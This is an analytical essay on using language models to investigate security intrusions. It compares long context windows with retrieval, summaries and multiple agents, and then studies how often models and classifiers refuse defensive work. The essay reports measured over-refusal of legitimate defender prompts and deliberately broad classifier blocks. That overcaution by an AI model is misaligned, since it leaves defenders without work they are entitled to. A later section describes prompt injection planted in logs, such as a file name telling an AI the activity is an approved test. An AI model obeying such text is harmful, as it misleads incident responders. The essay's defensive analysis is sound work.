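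The part about context windows went out of date within about three months, when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June with a million-token window. The model's licence has no regional restrictions, according to The Decoder. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed on 27 July with a window of the same size, according to SemiAnalysis. A team with the hardware can now give a model on an isolated network as much text at once as a customer of Anthropic or OpenAI can. GLM-5.2's files alone take up 1.51 terabytes, according to Willison, but a business that sells exploits can probably afford the machines.

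The claim about weaker reasoning has held up better. Pensar estimated in April 2026 that open-weight models had historically been about nine months behind the best closed ones. But the argument applies only to attackers whose need for secrecy rules out hosted models. A criminal willing to use one, perhaps with a stolen API key, faces neither limit.

Defenders can face restrictions on what they share with a model. Hosted models refused to analyse an attacker's commands for Hugging Face. Nyffenegger wrote that defenders face no such restrictions because the code is their own, but that reason doesn't apply to an attacker's commands.

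### Who pays to look everywhere?

A larger window is only useful to a defender who can afford to fill it. *Tipping the Scales*, a September 2025 paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), raised the problem of cost. It starts from the view that AI has helped defenders on balance so far. Traditional automated tools cost almost nothing to run once built, so a defender can use them everywhere.

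Every use of the most capable AI models costs money. A defender who wants to protect every system therefore has to pay in proportion to the number of systems, while an attacker can spend their whole budget on a few promising ones. *Tipping the Scales* compares this to employing human experts, since few organisations can afford to have them watch every system.

Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens in April 2026. At that price, reading the 1.6 billion tokens of firewall records once would cost about $39,000, more than twice Pensar's estimate of the cost of a successful takeover of the simulated network. Reading the 2.6-million-token attack log once would cost $66. Cost is therefore a serious obstacle to having a top model watch everything, but a minor one when the team has already gathered the evidence.

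Long inputs cost more with an agent because it normally resends its whole input to the model at every step. With 900,000 tokens in the window, 100 steps would cost $2,250 at the same price per token, before any discount for repeated text. That is affordable for a serious incident but not for each of the tens of thousands of alerts a SOC can receive in a day.

CNAS concedes that falling prices weaken its argument. The cost of a given level of ability had fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020. At that rate, the $39,000 reading would cost $3,900 a year later. But the attacker's model gets cheaper too, and the newest models still come out at high prices. CNAS left open the important question of whether spending more continues to buy better results. The AI Security Institute's test of Mythos Preview has since given some support to CNAS's concern, as the model kept improving as it used more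 tokens, with no sign of levelling off at 100 million.

Defenders can share costs in a way that attackers mostly can't. When Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 security flaws in its Firefox browser and then fixed them, everyone who installed the update benefited without paying for the search. This works for widely used software, but not for one company's logs and settings, which nobody else has a reason to check.

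### One path against all paths

The industry body Cloud Security Alliance has put the attacker's freedom to choose into a formula. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026), an attacker can reach a target by several paths, and each path has several layers of defence. If *b* is the chance of getting past a layer, then:

P(breach) = 1 − ∏ over paths (1 − ∏ over layers *b*)

The symbol ∏ means "multiply together". The attacker has to get past every layer on a path, so the inner product gives the chance that the path works. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that the path fails. The outer product gives the chance that every path fails, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one works.

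For example, if a path has three layers that each stop nine attempts in ten, an attempt along it succeeds 0.1% of the time. With 100 such paths, the chance of a breach is 9.5%. The table shows a few variations on this example.

| Paths | Layers on each path | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 3 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 4 | 1.0% |

PentesterLab's point about chains concerns the inner product in the same formula, where one strong layer is enough to block a path. The Cloud Security Alliance emphasises the outer product, where an attacker needs only one weak path to get in.

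The alliance concludes that a defender's most powerful move is to remove paths, for instance by cutting unnecessary connections between systems. The formula alone doesn't establish this, because in the table, removing 90 of the 100 paths helps exactly as much as adding one more layer to all of them. Preferring to remove paths makes sense if layers tend to fail together, which the alliance accepts they sometimes do. For example, an attacker with a stolen administrator password can switch off several layers at once.

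The numbers are illustrative. The alliance compares its model to the Drake Equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy from inputs nobody can measure well. The model also treats paths as independent, although in practice one stolen credential can open many of them.

A larger context window helps a defender because attack paths share credentials, settings and connections. If they were independent, as assumed above, a defender could check them one at a time with a small window, however many there were. With a larger window, the defender can see, for example, that 40 paths depend on the same account and close them all by fixing it. The Cloud Security Alliance considers this kind of mapping an ideal use of AI for defenders, but ranks it below removing paths, fixing flaws faster and strengthening the remaining layers.

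It gives fixing such a high priority because finding flaws is often no longer the slow part. In the model, the number of exploitable flaws settles at the number that appear each month divided by the fraction that defenders fix each month. If 20 appear each month and a company fixes a tenth of its open flaws, it will end up with about 200. Fixing a fifth would halve that. An AI model that reads more code at once can find more flaws, but the total falls only if somebody fixes them.

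The Cloud Security Alliance puts the typical time to fix a critical flaw in a data centre at about 60 days, while attackers take one to seven days to start using it. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with Mythos, participating organisations had patched fewer than 1% of the discoveries by the end of the first evaluation period. Some of the rest may not have been worth patching, and Mozilla's experience shows that an organisation with a fast release process can keep up. But a company that can't modify the products it runs may get only "a more accurate backlog", in the words of the alliance's *AI Security Asymmetry* (2026).

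## Do long context windows work better than search, summaries or many agents?

A defender whose logs are larger than the model's context window can filter them until the rest fits and have the model read it all at once, search for the relevant parts, summarise in stages, or divide the work among several agents. Each method loses different information, which is easier to see in a small invented intrusion.

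On Monday an accountant follows a link in an email and types a password into a fake login page. On Thursday somebody registers a new phone to receive the accountant's login codes. On Sunday somebody uses the accountant's login to download the payroll file, which sets off an alert.

Thursday's record is decisive but looks harmless, because forty other employees registered phones that week. It stands out only because the request came from the same network address as the website the accountant visited on Monday. If the team misses it, they will reset the password but leave the intruder's phone registered, and the intruder can use it to confirm another reset.

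### Searching for the relevant parts

Retrieval software often searches logs by meaning. It cuts the logs into chunks and turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It also turns the investigator's question into an embedding, then gives the model the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

If the investigator asks how the intruder got into the account, the chunks closest to the question will probably be about failed logins and password warnings. The phone registration reads like routine administration, so the model may never see it. The model may still give a plausible answer, with no sign that anything is missing.

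An agent that searches repeatedly can do better. It can look up which phone approved Sunday's login, search for that phone to find its registration on Thursday, and then search for the address the registration came from. These are exact searches, which ordinary software can run over billions of lines, so the model only has to choose each search.

*Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval on 17 recorded malware infections, with 94,948 log events and 129 questions. The system first ran prepared queries that counted and ranked suspicious events, such as security alerts and file downloads. The query results became the chunks, and the model received seven of them for each question. In one case, the alerts gave the infected machine's address but not its user. The model used that address to connect the alerts to login records that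 identified the user and download records that showed the malicious file.

The table gives the average percentage of correct answers that four of the eight models found, depending on how many chunks they received.

| Model | 1 chunk | 3 chunks | 7 chunks | 14 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39 | 72 | 94 | 94 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35 | 71 | 89 | 89 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 | 68 | 81 | 78 |
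| GPT-5.2 | 46 | 62 | 68 | 64 |

More evidence helped a lot at first, but going from seven chunks to fourteen didn't help any of these four models. GPT-5.2's decline may be partly because fourteen chunks exceeded the GPT models' input limits in the largest case.

The differences between models came mostly from their ability to combine evidence. On the 42 questions where no single chunk held the full answer, Claude Sonnet 4 found 89% of the correct answers, and the four GPT models found between 47% and 53%. These models are now old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones, but a defender should still test this ability separately from window size.

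Cadet and colleagues also gave the models raw logs without retrieval. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 received only the first 158 of 3,694 entries, and its score fell from 100% to 50%. All six models in this comparison identified the victim's machine, but none found the attacker's servers, which appeared later in the log.

This is a weak test of long context windows. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 both received exactly 22 log entries, although GPT-5.2 has a far larger window, so the software probably applied a fixed limit. The models failed because they never received the relevant entries, so the test doesn't show how well they would have reasoned over the whole log.

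The cost comparison is more informative. Reading all 3,694 entries in batches of 158 would take 24 model calls per question, or 192 for all eight questions. Retrieval needed eight calls and about 24,000 input tokens in total, which cost 12 cents with Claude Sonnet 4 and less than one cent with DeepSeek V3.

A second experiment is closer to the accountant's case. In a staged attack on a Windows network, the intruder requested a certificate (a digital identity document) in the administrator's name, received it through an ordinary user's account, and used it to log in as the administrator. Organisations routinely issue certificates and approve logins, so the models had to notice that the name on the request did not match the name on the certificate, and then connect the mismatch to the logins. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 each identified 25 of the 26 attack steps and reported no false ones.

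However, the researchers had developed their queries for the kinds of attack they were testing and checked them against known attack data. The queries had failed to extract the one step that both models missed, and they would probably miss more steps in an unfamiliar attack. The system also read the staged attack in windows of about five minutes. That suited an intruder whose main steps took 60 seconds, but it may not suit one who takes six days, as the accountant's intruder did.

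### Summaries, templates and memories

Staged summaries come in two main forms. The model can summarise each part of a log separately and then combine the summaries, or it can keep a running summary and update it after each part.

Both forms require choosing what matters before all the evidence is available. A summary of Monday's web traffic might record that staff visited several unfamiliar websites but omit the addresses. By Thursday, the model would have nothing to match the phone registration against. Investigators can look for such omissions by asking for the original record behind each statement in the summary. They can also use ordinary software to keep a full list of addresses, accounts and devices alongside the summaries, so that the model can still retrieve details the summaries omit.

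*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* measures how much summaries help. Its agent worked through 25 training scenarios with 229 questions, using forensic tools whose output could be very long. When an output passed a set limit, such as 64,000 tokens, the agent split it into pieces and updated a running summary after each one. The summariser also received the current question, which helped it select what to keep.

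Without summaries, GPT-4o ran out of context in 11 of the 25 scenarios and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in seven. With summaries, neither ran out. Both models date from 2024, and GPT-4o's window held 128,000 tokens, about an eighth of what leading models offer now. Summaries also helped when context didn't run out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never ran out in the malware scenarios, but it still scored 12.5 percentage points lower on them without summaries.

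GPT-5 did not fill its 400,000-token context window in any scenario. The table shows the average percentage of questions it answered correctly with the standard agent and with two changes to that agent.

| Type of evidence | Standard agent | Without summaries | All questions at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of a computer's memory | 76.3 | 64.9 | 62.4 |
| Malware | 75.7 | 77.2 | 61.1 |
| Network traffic | 88.4 | 82.1 | 74.7 |
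| Emails, log files and other evidence | 80.5 | 81.0 | 69.3 |

Summaries still helped with memory and network evidence, which produce the longest outputs, and made almost no difference elsewhere. But the samples are small. There were seven memory scenarios, so the 11-point difference equals less than one full scenario.

The last column shows a more consistent effect. GPT-5 scored 11 to 15 points lower in every category when it received all the questions together than when it worked on one at a time, as the standard agent did. The context window was large enough both times, so the drop came from how the work was organised.

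A third way to shrink a log is to group similar lines. *LLMLogAnalyzer* (Cai, Ryan and Karie, 2025) does this with Drain, an established algorithm that separates the fixed part of a log line from the parts that vary. The 41 phone registrations would become one template, "user registered phone from address", with a list of 41 users, phones and addresses. A model given only the template and the count would miss the clue, but a search of the list could still find it. For each question, the tool also chooses whether to search by keyword, event type or meaning.

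The tool scored 39 to 68% better than ChatGPT and two other chatbots on tasks such as summarising logs and spotting anomalies. One of the measures, ROUGE-1, counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer. An answer can score well on it and still leave out the one address that matters, so the gains may not carry over to real investigations.

Some systems keep a memory of earlier conclusions. Guo and Farooque (2025), in *Memory-Augmented Log Analysis with Phi-4-mini*, gave a small model its ten most recent summaries and a searchable store of older ones in which it had high confidence. It caught 98.7% of attack records, but only 53.7% of the records it flagged were attacks. These figures and its accuracy of 53.6% imply that it flagged about 99% of all records, so it did no better than if it had labelled every record an attack.

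Guo and Farooque warn that wrong summaries can enter the model's long-term memory and make later judgements worse. If the model decides on Thursday that the phone registrations were routine, it may rely on that conclusion on Sunday without rechecking the records.

Otsu, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heavy Log Curation*, compress recent history further, into a small number of learned "context tokens" that a language model receives along with the current log entry. The system then measures how surprising the entry is, using perplexity:

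perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) × Σ log *q*)

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the entry, and *q* is the probability the model assigned to each token, given the tokens before it and the compressed history. The perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of one half, and 50 if every token has a probability of one in fifty. The system smooths the scores over time, then flags entries that score above a threshold.

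The method needs no labelled attacks for training and is competitive with strong existing detectors on standard tests. It suits attacks that leave strange-looking records. The accountant's phone registration has ordinary wording, so its perplexity would be low unless the compressed history still included Monday's web address. That history covers a fixed number of previous entries, and a busy company would log so many between Monday and Thursday that the address would probably have dropped out.

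### Dividing the log among agents

With several agents, a coordinator gives each agent part of the evidence and combines their reports. This is the fastest method for a large log because the agents can work at the same time. Each agent also starts with a nearly empty context window.

The result depends on how the coordinator divides the evidence. If one agent reads the web logs and another reads the login records, the first sees Monday's website, the second sees Thursday's registration, and both may reasonably report nothing unusual. Dividing by day causes the same problem. If each agent instead receives all the records for a few employees, one agent sees all three of the accountant's records. That would work in this case but might hide an intruder who moves between employees' accounts.

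So the coordinator often needs a second round. It can send every agent a list of the addresses, accounts and devices the others found, and ask for matches. It can also look for gaps in the combined story by asking how the intruder obtained each login they used. In the accountant's case, the first reports don't explain the phone that approved Sunday's login, and that gap points to Thursday's events.

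Dividing the evidence among several agents has less experimental support than retrieval or summaries. Neither Cadet and colleagues nor *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* tested it. Tsegai and colleagues' triage system missed far fewer attacks when a separate agent challenged each verdict, but its agents debated the same alert instead of dividing up a large log. Hugging Face used several agents on a real intrusion but did not compare them with a single agent.

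### Reading everything in one window

Reading everything at once has an advantage over the other three methods because nobody has to guess in advance which records matter. The model has both Monday's address and Thursday's address in its context, so it can match them, although it may fail to.

The advertised context window is the most text a model accepts, and doesn't measure how well the model reasons over that much text. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023), which Guo and Farooque cite, found that models used information best when it was near the beginning or end of the input and worse when it was in the middle. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the 2026 security studies still give reasons for caution. The memory evidence fit easily in GPT-5's window, yet the model seemed to do better with summaries. Otsu and colleagues found that AIRTAG, an older and much smaller attack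 detector, performed worse when it read more than a certain number of tokens.

Too little context is also clearly harmful. When Cadet and colleagues raised the input limit from 20,000 to 60,000 characters in their largest case, the share of correct answers rose from 27% to 98%, because the smaller limit had cut off relevant evidence. But even 60,000 characters of log text is probably less than 30,000 tokens, a small part of a modern context window.

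These results suggest that accuracy rises until the relevant evidence is in the input, and then levels off or falls as irrelevant material accumulates. They don't show where the decline begins for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra or GLM-5.2, because none of the experiments tested a model of that generation or an input near a million tokens.

A security team can test this on its own logs. It can plant records of a staged intrusion in a quiet week's logs and ask the model to reconstruct the intrusion from 50,000 tokens, then 200,000, then 800,000, with the records in different places each time. The test should require the model to link several ordinary-looking records, because finding one strange line is much easier and a keyword search can often do it.

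Long inputs also take a lot of computation. Most language models use attention, in which each token draws information from the tokens before it. The standard form compares every token with every earlier one, so *n* tokens need about *n*²/2 comparisons in each layer of the network. An input of 200,000 tokens takes 20 billion comparisons per layer, and a million tokens takes 500 billion, which is 25 times as many for five times the text. Total computation grows somewhat more slowly, because other parts of the calculation grow only in proportion to the length. The model also has to keep data about every earlier token in memory while it writes its answer.

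Dividing the text among agents avoids much of this work. Ten agents that read 100,000 tokens each need 50 billion comparisons per layer in total, a tenth of what one agent needs for the full million. But they skip all comparisons between records given to different agents, including any between Monday's website and Thursday's phone.

Sparse attention, which GLM-5.2 uses, is another way to reduce computation. The model first runs a quick check to estimate which earlier tokens are likely to matter, then does the full comparison only with those. If each token attends to 2,000 others, for example, a million tokens need about 2 billion full comparisons per layer instead of 500 billion. The check adds some computation, but much less than it saves.

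Sparse attention is a little like retrieval inside the model, so it could miss a harmless-looking clue for the same reason retrieval can. The risk is probably smaller, because the selection is repeated for each token, which gives the model many chances to find a link. Still, two models with the same advertised context window of a million tokens may differ in how well they connect distant records, which is another reason to test them.

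### When the intruder writes the evidence

Logs record the file names, commands and web request text that intruders choose, so intruders write part of what the defender's model reads. At Hugging Face, according to noze, the attacking agents had a message format that worked even inside the text of an error message.

The simplest trick is to create a lot of noise. About 25,000 junk lines fill a million-token window and push out everything else. Grouping similar lines is a good defence because it can reduce near-identical lines to one template and a count, but it works less well when the noise varies.

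Noise can also distort rankings. The queries in Cadet and colleagues' system kept only the ten most frequent items of each kind, and in one case this dropped the eleventh of the attacker's command-and-control addresses without warning. Nobody had tried to hide that address, but an intruder could hide one deliberately by making other addresses busier. Defenders can raise the limit, as the researchers suggest, and should also look at rare items, since these will often include a careful intruder's activity.

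Decoys are harder to filter out because they look like real attacks. An intruder might leave signs of a break-in on one server to draw attention away from another. Hugging Face had to separate decoys from real damage in its investigation. The best check is a record that the intruder could not alter. For example, the company used network traffic records to rule out bulk copying of the database that the agents had read.

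An intruder can also plant instructions for the model, such as a line in a file name telling any AI that reads it to treat the activity as an approved test. This is called prompt injection, and it works because a model receives instructions and evidence as the same kind of text and can mistake evidence for instructions. noze's summary of the Hugging Face timeline mentions no such attempt, but attackers have more reason to try it as more defenders use models to read logs.

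A sentence that an intruder plants in the evidence affects the four methods differently. In one long window, it can influence how the model reads all the other evidence. With retrieval, it has no effect unless the search selects it, but an intruder can guess what investigators will ask and write text to match. Staged summaries may be the most vulnerable, because a summary can repeat the false claim as an ordinary statement without its source. With many agents, it's possible that only one reads the planted text, but that agent can pass on any instruction it contains in a free-text report. The coordinator can limit the damage by accepting reports only as fixed fields, such as a time, an address and a record number.

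No wording of the prompt reliably prevents this, so defenders should limit what a deceived model can do. A model that reads hostile logs should have read-only tools and no unrestricted internet access, and a person should approve any action it proposes. It should also cite the original record for every finding. Cadet and colleagues required their models to list the files that supported each answer. This makes answers quicker to check, but a model can still cite a real file and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

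### Did Hugging Face need a long window?

Hugging Face's investigation used GLM-5.2, which accepts a million tokens, but the company's disclosure doesn't show whether the long window helped. The company doesn't state there how much text any agent read at once, and it credits "LLM-driven analysis agents", so several agents may have shared the work.

The team also organised the evidence into a nine-phase replay of the attack and about 6,280 clusters, which hold an average of 2.8 actions each. If one typical action of 150 tokens could represent each cluster, the log would shrink from 2.6 million tokens to about 940,000, just small enough to fit in GLM-5.2's context window. At 50 tokens per cluster, it would shrink to about 310,000.

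Most of the tasks could be done in pieces. Ordinary software can sort actions by time. An agent can extract addresses and stolen credentials from one part of the log without seeing the others, and software can then merge the lists and remove duplicates. Agents can also check suspected decoys one action at a time.

Even the decoding, which uncovered most of the stolen secrets, may not have needed much context. Once the team had the attackers' key, a program could apply it to the whole log. The attackers had split their messages into pieces, but according to noze the pieces carried sequence numbers, so a program could also put them back in order.

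A long window may still have saved time. An agent could have read the attackers' encoding program together with many of its outputs, or followed a whole evening's activity without losing track. Hugging Face could measure the window's effect by rerunning the analysis with a limit of 200,000 tokens and comparing the timelines and lists of credentials. Until then, the case is better evidence for dividing and organising a log than for reading it all at once. This log was easier to organise than most because it contained little ordinary traffic.

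A long context window helps most when two records are related in meaning but share no address or account name that would link them. Suppose the accountant's intruder had phoned the help desk and persuaded someone to register the new phone. The help desk's note might record that the caller claimed to have lost a phone while travelling, while the office door log shows the accountant at work that morning. An exact search for "travelling" wouldn't find the door log entry, but a model that reads both records might notice the contradiction.

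Long windows also help with source code and configuration, and early in an investigation, when nobody knows what to search for. But when the evidence runs to billions of tokens, or when records share exact names and numbers, a defender will usually gain more from searching well and dividing the work carefully than from a larger window.

Search and long context windows work well together. In the accountant's case, an agent could search backwards from the phone that approved Sunday's login, find Thursday's registration and Monday's website, and collect every record about the accountant from that week. Those records might come to 2,000 lines, or about 80,000 tokens. A model with a 200,000-token window could read them all at once and still have room for the help desk's notes.

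## Why do models refuse defensive work, and how often?

None of these methods helps if the model or its provider refuses to process the evidence. A responder has to work out where a refusal came from, because rewording the question may resolve only some kinds.

### Where a request can stop

Some refusals come from the model itself. The developer writes a policy, gathers example requests that the model should answer or decline, and trains the model on them. When the model refuses, the user gets an ordinary reply that says it can't help or suggests a professional. The model may also give an answer too vague to act on, which is the hardest kind of refusal to notice because it looks like a weak model's answer.

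A safety classifier works separately from the model that writes the answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, describes a classifier with two stages. A probe reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, and passes any traffic that seems related to cybersecurity to a second model. The second model considers the probe's result when deciding whether to block the conversation.

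A request can be blocked even if the user typed nothing suspicious. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results. If a responder attaches a log and asks for a timeline, an intruder's command in the log can therefore trigger a block.

In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked cybersecurity request to Fable 5 or 5.1 goes by default to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Opus has its own safeguards, so this second attempt can fail too. The user sees a notice and a label on the reply, and the conversation stays on Opus. Switching back to Fable may cause another block, because the flagged text is still in the conversation. Customers who connect their own software to the model get no second attempt unless they have set one up. Otherwise, the reply ends with a code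 for the reason.

When a request triggers the classifiers, rerouting removes the benefit of choosing the newer model. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because the classifiers fired throughout Anthropic's tests of its hacking ability. Users still get Fable's full ability for log analysis that doesn't trigger the classifiers.

Providers also set limits on accounts. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos, so ordinary customers never see it refuse a request. Anthropic also lists offline monitoring among its safeguards, so a customer could in principle lose access over requests that the model answered at the time.

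In recent Claude models, the classifiers probably cause more refusals of harmless work than training does. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, without its classifiers, on harmless requests about sensitive subjects. The model declined none of them without extra instructions, and 0.34% with the instructions the consumer app adds. But the test covered 16 policy areas, so it is only indirect evidence about security work.

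### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic sorts security work into four groups, and trained Fable 5's classifiers to treat them differently.

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, command and control, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block for general users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
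| Benign | Log analysis, incident response, malware reverse engineering | Allow |

By Anthropic's definition, a block on log analysis is a mistake, but the company deliberately accepts some mistakes of this kind. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", where Anthropic sets the classifiers to trigger on requests it knows are probably harmless. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

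The margin exists because a classifier can't perfectly separate attackers' requests from defenders'. A stricter classifier catches more attackers but also blocks more defenders. Because attackers are probably a small minority of users, most of the people it blocks can be legitimate even when it is very accurate.

Suppose 100 of every 100,000 security requests come from attackers, and a classifier catches 99% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It blocks 99 requests from attackers and 999 legitimate ones, so about ten in eleven blocks are mistakes. If catching the one remaining malicious request meant wrongly flagging 3% of legitimate requests, the provider would block about 2,000 more legitimate requests. That could still be worth it if the remaining attacker could do enough damage.

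### What happened to 2,390 student prompts

The most detailed public count of refusals comes from Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect working systems while professionals attack them. Each exchange was one prompt and one reply from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

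Software searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't help", mentions of policy and warnings about misuse, and counted any match as a refusal. It also searched each prompt, marking it as containing attack vocabulary if it included any of 11 words, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and as claiming authorisation if it included phrases such as "blue team" (the defending side) or "authorized".

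| Prompts | Refused (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2 |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5 |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2 |
| To Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6 |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5 |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2 |
| Claiming authorisation | 21.8 |
| Not claiming authorisation | 11.6 |
| System hardening | 43.8 |
| Malware analysis | 34.3 |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7 |
| Incident response | 18.9 |
| Log analysis | 0 |

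The models refused prompts containing any of the 11 attack-related words nearly three times as often as other prompts. But these words can't explain most refusals, because the published rates imply that nearly nine in ten were of prompts without them. Only about 5% of the prompts, or roughly 120, contained any of the words.

Surprisingly, the model refused more often when students said they were defenders or were taking part in a sanctioned competition. Campbell and colleagues suggest this may be because the claim signals that a request is sensitive, or because models have learned to associate such claims with attackers who make them falsely.

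Students may also have mentioned their authorisation mainly when they were asking for something risky. To test this, the researchers had a model rewrite refused prompts without the claims of authorisation, and the group's refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the simple comparison, but the fall amounts to only around ten prompts. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so some of the refused prompts might have succeeded if resent unchanged, and the researchers don't report that comparison.

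The highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, was for prompts with both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation. The other published figures imply that there were about ten such prompts, of which the models refused five, so the sample is too small for the rate to be a sound basis for planning.

### Is it the words or the meaning?

Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict which prompts the models had refused. A predictor using embeddings, which capture a text's meaning, had an AUC of 0.827, while one using attack words and claims of authorisation together had an AUC of 0.572. AUC is the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen refused prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

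Refused prompts also tended to resemble one another. Campbell and colleagues looked at the ten prompts closest in meaning to each prompt. The models had refused 32.7% of the neighbours of refused prompts, compared with 12.3% of the neighbours of answered ones. The researchers conclude that models have learned a region of meaning close to harmful requests, which also contains many defensive ones.

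This is plausible, and it fits the fact that most refused prompts had none of the 11 words. But the word list was unlikely to score well, however strongly its words affect the prompts that contain them, because it matches only 5% of prompts and can't separate refused prompts from answered ones among the other 95%. Embeddings reflect a prompt's meaning but also its vocabulary, including hundreds of words that aren't on the list. The researchers did not measure how close the refused prompts were to actual harmful requests, so it is unclear what the region represents.

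Defenders probably can't reliably prevent refusals by avoiding a few alarming words, because something broader about the subject triggers most of them.

### How far to trust the 12.2%

Automatic labelling is the biggest weakness. One search pattern matches "could be used for", so the software would label a helpful answer as a refusal if it said that a command "could be used for" checking open connections. It would also label a uselessly vague answer as help if the answer contained no apology.

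Three of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand. The software had labelled half of them as refusals, and the researchers only 35%. The two agreed on 80% of the replies, so the software raised 35 false alarms among the 100 replies it flagged and missed five refusals among the 100 it passed. In the full study, it flagged 291 replies and passed 2,099. The same error rates would give about 102 false alarms and 105 missed refusals, which almost cancel out, so the researchers' conclusion that their published rates are upper bounds doesn't quite follow.

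So the overall rate may be about right even though many of the individual labels are wrong, but five missed refusals is a small sample to judge from. The errors matter more for the smaller groups, and the paper's text doesn't give the number of prompts per task. The 43.8% for system hardening could come from as few as seven refusals out of 16 prompts.

Sources disagree about what the 12.2% covers. The paper combines flat refusals, polite deflections and weakened answers into one figure. But Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, describes it as the rate of outright refusals and says that weakened answers would raise it. The published search patterns mostly catch explicit phrases, so many weakened answers probably went uncounted.

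The study also assumes that every prompt was defensive, which is doubtful. In one of its examples, a student asks for a program that tries default passwords on every web application on a network, to train a team for a competition try-out. Llama refused, then answered a reworded version. The student may have had a good reason, but refusing this request isn't obviously a mistake.

All three models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a defender would be refused now. The study also counted only single exchanges, although a student who is refused can ask again. The researchers describe comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score but give no result, so we don't know whether the refusals made anyone worse at defending a network.

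### Why did log analysis succeed there and fail at Hugging Face?

The students' models refused none of the log-analysis prompts, yet hosted models blocked Hugging Face's team when it tried to analyse a log. The way the study sorted its prompts partly explains the difference. The software checked each prompt for eight tasks in a fixed order and used the first match. Log analysis came last, after malware, vulnerabilities, incidents, hardening, passwords, firewalls and network scans. A request for help finding malware in a log would have counted as malware analysis, where the refusal rate was 34.3%. The log-analysis group held only prompts that mentioned none of the other subjects, so they were bound to look harmless.

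A student might need only one sentence to ask how to search a log for failed logins, but Hugging Face had to send the attack material itself. Under Anthropic's scheme, the task was in the benign group, but much of the text was in the prohibited group.

The safeguards had also changed shortly before Hugging Face used Fable in July. The model was presumably Fable 5, since Fable 5.1 did not come out until September. Anthropic had restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after the US government lifted a short-lived export restriction, and had added a classifier that it expected to flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Hugging Face began its investigation about two weeks later, so the team may have met the strictest safeguards that Anthropic had yet applied to a public model.

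None of this proves that a classifier caused the refusals, since Hugging Face didn't say what did. The length of the log may also have contributed to them.

### One passage in two hundred

Suppose a responder has a million tokens of logs, which is 200 passages of 5,000 tokens. If each passage has a chance *p* of triggering a block, and the passages are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* passages blocks the file is:

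P(block) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A file of 200 passages gets through only if every passage does. If *p* is 0.5%, the chance of that is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the responder has about a 63% chance of a block.

| Chance per passage | 10 passages | 50 passages | 200 passages | 1,000 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 22% | 63% | 99% |

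A safeguard that seems almost perfect on short questions can therefore be a serious obstacle for someone who wants to use a whole context window. Keeping the risk for the 200-passage file below 5% would require an error rate of about one in 4,000 passages.

The 0.5% is only an illustration, but it is a reasonable size. *SkillShield* (2026) presents a method of adding written security rules to an AI coding agent's instructions, and reports how often six models with these rules refused 731 ordinary programming tasks on safety grounds. The rate was 0.68% or lower in 32 of 36 set-ups, and 16.3% in the worst. The worst results came from rules based on past failures, which described warning signs so broad that they also appeared in ordinary tasks. An attack log would contain many more of these signs than an ordinary task does.

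Real passages aren't independent, and this changes the answer a lot. Suppose 95 files in 100 contain nothing suspicious and never trigger a block, while the other five are attack logs in which every passage has a 10% chance of triggering one. The average chance per passage is still 0.5%. The provider now blocks only about 5% of the files, but that includes almost all the attack logs. A provider could therefore report a very low error rate across all its customers while nearly every customer with a real intrusion to investigate got a refusal.

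A classifier may also assess the whole conversation instead of each passage separately. The surrounding text could then show that the user is investigating an attack, or it could make the conversation look more suspicious.

The responder can limit the loss by sending the log's 200 passages separately. The provider will then block one on average, and the model will read the other 199. But the blocked passage is more likely than most to contain the attack code, which at Hugging Face hid most of the stolen secrets.

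### What is known about the 2026 models

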